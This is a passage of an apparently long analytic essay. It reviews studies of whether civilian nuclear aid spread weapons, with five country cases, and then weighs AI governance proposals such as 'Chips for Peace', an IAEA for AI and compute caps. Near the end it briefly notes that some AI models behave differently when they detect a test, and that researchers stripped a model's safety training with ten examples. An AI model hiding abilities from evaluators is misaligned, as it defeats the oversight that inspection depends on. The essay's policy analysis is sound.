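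Miller looked only at power reactors. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a reactor operating or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 per cent a year, against 0.20 per cent for the others. These rates correspond to only about four and eleven starts respectively. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher for countries with a power programme, a difference he could not distinguish from chance. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. When he counted only operating reactors, the raw rate was slightly lower for countries with them than for those without, because only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began a weapons programme.

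Miller concludes that the two restraints roughly cancel the technical advantage. His data are consistent with that, but four cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The data are better evidence against the old belief that power stations routinely lead to bombs, since by his count 28 countries started or inherited power reactors and never pursued a weapon.

| Study | Help counted | Period | Result | Main weakness |
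|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | civilian nuclear agreements | 1950–2000 | more weapons programmes and more bombs | many agreements led to little actual aid |
| Kroenig | enrichment, reprocessing, weapon-grade material, weapon designs | 1945–2000 | about eight times the chance of a bomb | rests on three countries |
| Miller | power reactors operating or under construction | 1954–2000 | no clear effect | very few weapons programmes to compare |

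### Did power programmes give early warning?

Miller tested the first restraint with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that sought the bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons work in 15 per cent of assessments where the country had a power programme and in 52 per cent where it had none, which seems to support the case for early warning. But they also overestimated the work in 48 per cent of assessments where there was a power programme, against 15 per cent where there was none. Power reactors made American analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate, since they were right in about a third of assessments in both groups. The government chose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may be skewed.

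Suspicion could still be useful because it led to pressure. Countries seeking the bomb faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a nuclear power programme and 9 per cent of the years when they did not.

Iraq and North Korea pursued weapons in secret without power stations, so refusing to sell them power reactors would not have closed their routes to a bomb. American intelligence was slow to understand both programmes. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on buying a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was meanwhile turning to enrichment. North Korea began building a plutonium-producing reactor around 1980. American intelligence spotted the construction in 1982 but took two more years to realise how large the reactor was.

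### Who asks for help, and who gets it

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because countries don't receive nuclear aid at random. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that half of those 10 will build one whether or not anybody helps them. Eight of the 10 get foreign help, as do 20 of the 90 countries that want only electricity or research. Four of the 28 countries that got help will have bombs, or 14 per cent, compared with one of the 72 that didn't, or 1.4 per cent. Help would seem to multiply the risk by ten even though it had no effect.

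Kroenig tried to address this by comparing recipients with countries that got no sensitive help but were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other measures. The estimated effect grew to about thirteenfold. But he could match countries only on what he could measure, which did not include how much a government privately wanted a bomb. A country that asks for a weapon design has presumably already decided that it wants one. The comparison limited to countries with weapons programmes, which gave the fourfold estimate, is more convincing, although some of those governments were much more determined than others.

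Aid would also look safer than it is if suppliers had helped only countries they trusted, but there is little evidence that they chose this way. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that strategic interests explain sensitive assistance and that economic motives do not. Suppliers tended to help countries with which they shared an enemy. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, reaches a similar conclusion about civilian aid and finds very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided it.

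The resulting bias could go either way. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier is in danger and so has its own reasons to want a bomb, which makes aid look more harmful than it is. Aid to an ally under the supplier's nuclear protection looks safer than it is, because the ally has less need of a bomb. Miller also considers whether Washington kept power reactors away from the riskiest countries. He finds that it succeeded only in Libya, which had already started a weapons programme, so this probably did not distort his results much.

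### Five countries that had American help

Unlike the statistics, the histories of individual countries can show which equipment and people went into a weapons effort. The United States helped all five countries below, and three of them built bombs.

| Country | Main American supply | Inspection of it | Main route to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 5-megawatt research reactor at Soreq, 1960 | American, later IAEA | plutonium from the French-built Dimona plant |
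| South Africa | SAFARI-1 research reactor, 1965 | IAEA | uranium from its own enrichment plant |
| Pakistan | 5-megawatt research reactor, 1965 | IAEA | uranium from centrifuges of European design, with Chinese help |
| Iran | 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, 1967 | IAEA | centrifuges from the Pakistani network; no bomb |
| Taiwan | 1-megawatt research reactor, 1961; power reactors and their fuel from the 1970s | American, later IAEA | plutonium from a Canadian-built reactor; no bomb |

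According to Kroenig, Israel's nuclear programme in the late 1950s amounted to an atomic energy commission and the small reactor project at Soreq. France then built the Dimona reactor and its reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists, gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis watch French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. American training may have helped Israeli scientists use the French assistance, but the United States did not supply the material or the weapon design.

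The Soreq agreement also did not help Washington stop Israel's weapons programme. American intelligence learned about Dimona only after construction was well under way, and American scientists toured the site several times in the 1960s without finding the underground reprocessing plant. Washington had obtained these visits through diplomatic pressure rather than the agreement, and threatening to withhold a few kilograms of research fuel would have given it little leverage.

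In South Africa, American help mattered more as education. A. J. A. Roux, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Board, publicly credited American training and assistance with much of the programme's early progress. South Africa then developed its own enrichment process, justified building a plant by citing its plans for nuclear power, and eventually made enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs. American intelligence mostly underestimated the effort despite the power programme, which counts against Miller's first restraint.

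The United States stopped sending fuel for SAFARI-1 in the 1970s, and South Africa began making its own. Washington also withheld enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town, but South Africa found other sources. Miller argues that pressure failed partly because other governments were also punishing South Africa for apartheid, so its leaders did not expect that giving up the bomb would end the sanctions. South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

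Munir Ahmad Khan, who led the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991, had trained at the Argonne reactor school. This is about as direct a link as one can find between Atoms for Peace and a weapons programme. Pakistan's research reactor contributed experience, but the bomb material came from a centrifuge plant based on designs A. Q. Khan had stolen. According to Kroenig, China supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant worked.

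Pakistan's only power reactor was Canadian and ran on natural uranium, so the United States had no fuel supply it could threaten to cut off. It imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, then waived them when it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American priorities weakened the pressure on Pakistan at least as much as the lack of American nuclear exports did.

Before the 1979 revolution, the United States could use Iran's interest in American power reactors to bargain over reprocessing. The revolution ended that relationship. Iran's weapons effort began during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, while construction of its German-designed power station at Bushehr was suspended. Enrichment technology came later from Pakistan.

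The Tehran research reactor may have been more useful to Iran as a justification for enrichment than as a source of material. After the United States stopped supplying its fuel, Argentina converted the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. When that fuel began to run low, Iran started enriching uranium to 20 per cent in 2010 and said that the reactor needed it. Reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. By then the United States had no nuclear supplies left to withhold. The sanctions that preceded the 2015 deal went far beyond nuclear trade, and they worked largely because Washington persuaded or forced other countries to join.

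**Taiwan** is the clearest case in which American control of fuel worked as leverage. In the 1970s it had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium, and France helped it with reprocessing. It also imported over 80 per cent of its energy and was building American power reactors to reduce its dependence on oil. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss how to answer American demands. According to an account Miller quotes, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

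Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence as well as its nuclear fuel, and both gave Washington leverage. Miller dates Taiwan's retreat to the late 1970s, but it was not final. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the Canadian-built reactor. Without the informant, the fuel contracts and inspections might not have been enough to stop the weapons programme.

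### Why power stations gave more leverage than research reactors

The five histories suggest a way to reconcile the statistical studies. A research reactor trains people but needs only a few kilograms of fuel, so it adds to a country's skills without giving the supplier much leverage. A power station needs tonnes of fuel every year or so, and a government that loses its supply may have to ration electricity. Fuhrmann counted both kinds of help and found more danger of proliferation, while Miller counted only the kind that creates dependence and found little. Miller explains the difference in much the same way.

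Sweden shows how dependence on American supplies could affect a weapons programme that had not fully started. Swedish officials planned their first power reactors partly as a source of plutonium for bombs. But the heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 the officials had also concluded that reactors using enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States would supply that fuel, subject to inspection, and kept its price low partly to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, and Miller does not claim that the fuel supply was decisive.

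Miller acknowledges that Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden are easy cases for his argument because all three were allies or friends of the United States. South Africa, which had fewer friends and another source of fuel, did not yield.

### Getting the uranium back

The 1958 decision to allow research fuel enriched to 90 per cent left weapon-grade uranium in dozens of countries. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert research reactors to uranium enriched below 20 per cent. Providing the same amount of uranium-235 takes four and a half times as much uranium at 20 per cent enrichment as at 90 per cent, and a reactor core has limited room. Engineers therefore had to develop denser fuels before many reactors could switch.

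The United States was slow to recover the old fuel. It let its policy of taking back highly enriched fuel lapse in 1988 and did not fully restore it until 1996. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that about 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium had gone abroad. The return programme covered only about 5,200 kilograms, and the inspector general expected the department to recover around half of that. If the other 2,600 kilograms were all enriched to 90 per cent, they would contain more than 90 times the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. The true figure would be lower, because reactors had already burned part of the fuel.

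That same year, the United States started a larger effort that also covered Soviet-supplied fuel. By the early 2020s, American programmes had removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from all sources. Nobody is known to have made a bomb from American research fuel, but removing the risk took decades.

South Africa shows the difference between supplied and home-made material. In 2011 the United States took back 6.3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in used fuel it had supplied. South Africa has kept roughly 200 kilograms that it enriched itself, most of it from its dismantled bombs, despite American requests to give it up.

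### How much the conditions mattered

The main results of the three studies do not separate nuclear help that came with inspections from help that came without them. The argument for requiring inspections therefore has to rely on evidence about the kinds of technology involved and about individual countries.

The case for American policy is strongest for its refusal to share enrichment and reprocessing technology. Help with sensitive nuclear technology shortened the path to a bomb in Israel, China and Pakistan. Countries that received such help may already have been more likely to seek weapons, but that probably does not account for all of the effect Kroenig found, since all three received equipment or designs that would have taken years to develop. The American refusal did not stop other suppliers, but it kept the United States, the largest supplier, out of that trade.

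The evidence that inspection slowed the spread of weapons is weaker. No inspected American reactor provided the material for a bomb in any of the five countries. Inspection may have deterred diversion, or governments may simply have had better sources of material than small reactors. There is more direct evidence that dependence on fuel restrained countries, at least where they needed the electricity, had no other seller and valued American protection. Washington also had to be willing to use its leverage, and in Pakistan it put other goals first.

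Conditions on nuclear aid were least able to control the use of training, because a supplier can ask for uranium back but can't take back what an engineer has learned. Fuhrmann's warning is therefore most plausible for training. But Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union could also teach nuclear science, so an American refusal would have reduced the supply of training without ending it.

Miller cites data showing that 21 countries, 15 of them with nuclear power programmes, built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. He counts this as a success for political restraint, since countries without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war. But they could still build a bomb fairly quickly if their circumstances changed, and some research suggests that this ability gives them bargaining power.

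Miller thinks the United States should try to sell more reactors to regain leverage, and should therefore stop demanding the "gold standard" ban on enrichment and reprocessing, which drives buyers to Russia. Washington could discourage such plants more quietly, through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. His evidence supports selling reactors more than it supports being less strict about enrichment, and he never proposes that the United States supply an enrichment plant. The enrichment plant now under discussion for Saudi Arabia would count as sensitive assistance by Kroenig's definition.

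## What do writers on AI governance take from this history?

Most writers on AI governance take from this history the idea that a country that leads in a technology can offer access to it in return for inspection or restraint. In many of their proposals, advanced computer chips take the place of enriched uranium. The comparison works fairly well for chips but poorly for trained AI models, which anyone who has the files can copy. Several writers also describe the nuclear bargain as neater than it was.

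### Sharing in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model the bargain as a mathematical game between two states, one of them ahead by some number of discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery brings a steady benefit, which the leader keeps if it alone knows the discovery and shares if both states know it. Any new discovery may also turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser from then on. Research can also cause accidents, which hurt both states.

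Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. The leader hands over an older discovery for every new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, the deal ends for good. The leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the laggard gets knowledge without doing the research itself, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether both states agree to the deal often depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard close behind would rather try to overtake, while a leader far ahead may have little reason to share. In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of success in each period, a discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, and the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. The deal holds only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the harm only equals the benefit, no gap works, because the leader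 does not fear a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard who is far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if they are very large, both states race whatever the gap.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes fails where sharing knowledge would work. As the gap grows, the leader has less need to pay, and a laggard who foresees this refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can sometimes hold without inspectors, even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This can happen when, for example, the breakthrough is far off or an accident would do great harm.

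Stafford and Trager test the model against the NPT, but it fits Atoms for Peace less well. The United States helped pay for reactors in Thailand and South Vietnam, which posed no threat of building a bomb. In the model, a leader that far ahead would share mainly to prevent accidents, but the United States wanted allies and customers. It expected other suppliers to step in if it refused, a possibility the two-player model leaves out. The penalty for cheating was also different. When a leader in the model stops sharing knowledge, the laggard keeps everything it has already learned, whereas a supplier that stops sending fuel can eventually shut down a power station.

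### Chips in return for inspection

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models its proposal directly on Eisenhower's speech. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe ones, and stop countries outside the group from undercutting these rules. Their main leverage would be control of the chips and data centres that developers need to train such systems. A country that broke the rules could lose access to both.

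The benefits might include subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity, help adapting models to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. The United States dealt with a similar risk in its 1955 research agreements by leasing the fuel and requiring its return. Remote access to a model is like such a lease because the supplier can end it, while a shipment of chips is more like a sale.

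*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system closer to the American agreements for cooperation. An International AI Agency would promote research and develop safeguards, and only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the best chips. Belfield thinks the chip trade would be easier to control than the nuclear trade because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civil and military uses has between 6 and 59 makers.

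The United States nearly set worldwide terms for chip sales. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a rule from President Joe Biden's administration would have placed almost no restrictions on close allies, kept the existing ban on sales to countries such as China and Russia, and put most other countries in a group between them. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose aims included sharing technology, according to NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute. O'Keefe had warned that "Chips for Peace" might have to compete with Chinese offers that asked for less. American officials had the same worry about rival reactor suppliers in the 1950s.

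### Calls for an IAEA for AI

At a summit in New Delhi, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led governance body that would include China (The Express Tribune, 2026, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*). In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to begin building a global agency at the UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026.

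Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the training of AI models, track chips and check how their owners used them. According to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), training that used more than 10²² calculations would need monitoring, and training that used more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit. The treaty would cover computing clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

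Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a similar "pause button" and cite the NPT and the IAEA as precedents. Both proposals borrow more from nuclear inspection than from the promotion of nuclear power, which makes them closer to the Baruch Plan than to Atoms for Peace. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve special inspections unanimously, so either country could block one. Baruch wanted to rule out a veto over penalties. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

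### What an inspector could count

Many critics doubt that an AI agency would have anything concrete to measure. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

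Rost's contrast makes nuclear inspection look better than it is. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and they cannot account exactly for the plutonium in a large reprocessing plant, where some of it sticks in the pipes. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted one by one. If a data centre received 100,000 chips and now holds 99,900, exactly 100 are missing.

However, counting chips does not show what they have been computing, and it is little help once training is over. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the kind of material balance the IAEA uses would show no loss.

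Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the Agency's tools. A shared database of news, research and trade records seemed the most practical, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Krawec rated a full inventory of data-centre hardware much lower, since it would need a central body with the power to demand one. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, concluded from Iran in June 2025 that even good access might not prevent a crisis.

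### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

| | Enriched uranium for power reactors | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | yes, with some measurement error | yes, one by one | they cannot know how many copies exist |
| Does a buyer need regular deliveries? | yes, because reactors burn it | only to replace old chips or expand | no |
| Can a buyer make more? | only with an enrichment plant | only with a chip industry | yes, by copying the file |

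The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is strongest on supply. O'Keefe reported in 2024 that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

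A large share of supply does not guarantee leverage. The United States still had most of the world's enrichment capacity when its customers began to buy elsewhere. Chips can also be smuggled, and Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe accepts that its success would seriously weaken "Chips for Peace" unless China joined.

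The American lead in AI models is much shorter than its lead in enriched uranium was. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export restrictions, released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, that rivalled the leading ones. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. A country that lost access to an American model could download a fairly good substitute, but it would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and many more to train a better one. So the United States can bargain more effectively with large amounts of computing power than with access to a capable model.

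Chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that AI's general usefulness makes the nuclear model unsound. O'Keefe and Belfield reply that their rules would apply only to the most capable systems, whose training takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. That answer depends on training staying expensive. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case.

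### Dangerous gifts and slow inspectors

Sharing AI in return for restraint could give away the ability that the bargain was meant to contain. A nuclear supplier could sell a reactor and refuse to sell an enrichment plant, but a single AI model might help one user with medicine and another with a biological weapon. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars disagree about whether the bargain did more harm than good even in the nuclear case.

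O'Keefe proposes testing models for dangerous abilities first and restricting those that have them. But as Rost says, such tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Safeguards inside a model can also be fragile. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. And no supplier can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas the United States did recover part of the weapon-grade uranium it had sent abroad, though this took decades.

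Time is another difficulty. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the IAEA's founding, while Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting early with a limited chip-inspection system whose powers could grow. The IAEA's powers did grow this way, but in large part because Soviet policy changed and, later, because of the discoveries in Iraq.

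An AI agency might have fewer sites to inspect than the IAEA. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to ten companies. The IAEA inspects more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament.

### What the authors leave out

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and examples of bold proposals. One warning, drawn from the Baruch Plan, is that rivals are unlikely to accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union did object to the plan on these grounds, although Stalin may not have wanted any agreement.

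One common objection to an IAEA for AI is less reliable because it gets the history wrong. Hatz lists the objection that people disagree about AI risks today, whereas there was a "unified response" to Hiroshima. The failure of the UN talks on atomic control showed that there was no such unity.

Stafford and Trager say the United States ratified the NPT in 1968, but it only signed the treaty that year. More seriously, they miscite Kroenig as evidence that civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely. Kroenig found that effect only for sensitive help, such as enrichment plants, not for ordinary reactors. His actual finding would have helped their argument, since it suggests that a leader can share some technology without sharing the most dangerous part.

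Wasil, Barnett and colleagues write in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the IAEA can inspect countries to make sure they are not secretly building nuclear facilities, but they do not mention that its strongest powers to look for such facilities come from the Additional Protocol, which countries can decline. O'Keefe compares chips to highly enriched uranium, but American leverage over nuclear power programmes came mainly from low-enriched fuel, which customers had to keep buying.

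Hatz does not discuss the bilateral agreements through which the United States first traded access for inspection, or the exception it made by letting Euratom inspect itself. That exception matters for "Chips for Peace", which relies on American allies to regulate themselves in good faith. Other governments cited Euratom's self-inspection to argue against stricter rules. O'Keefe does not credit the Soviet Union with any part in building the IAEA, but it pressed hardest to end the exception.
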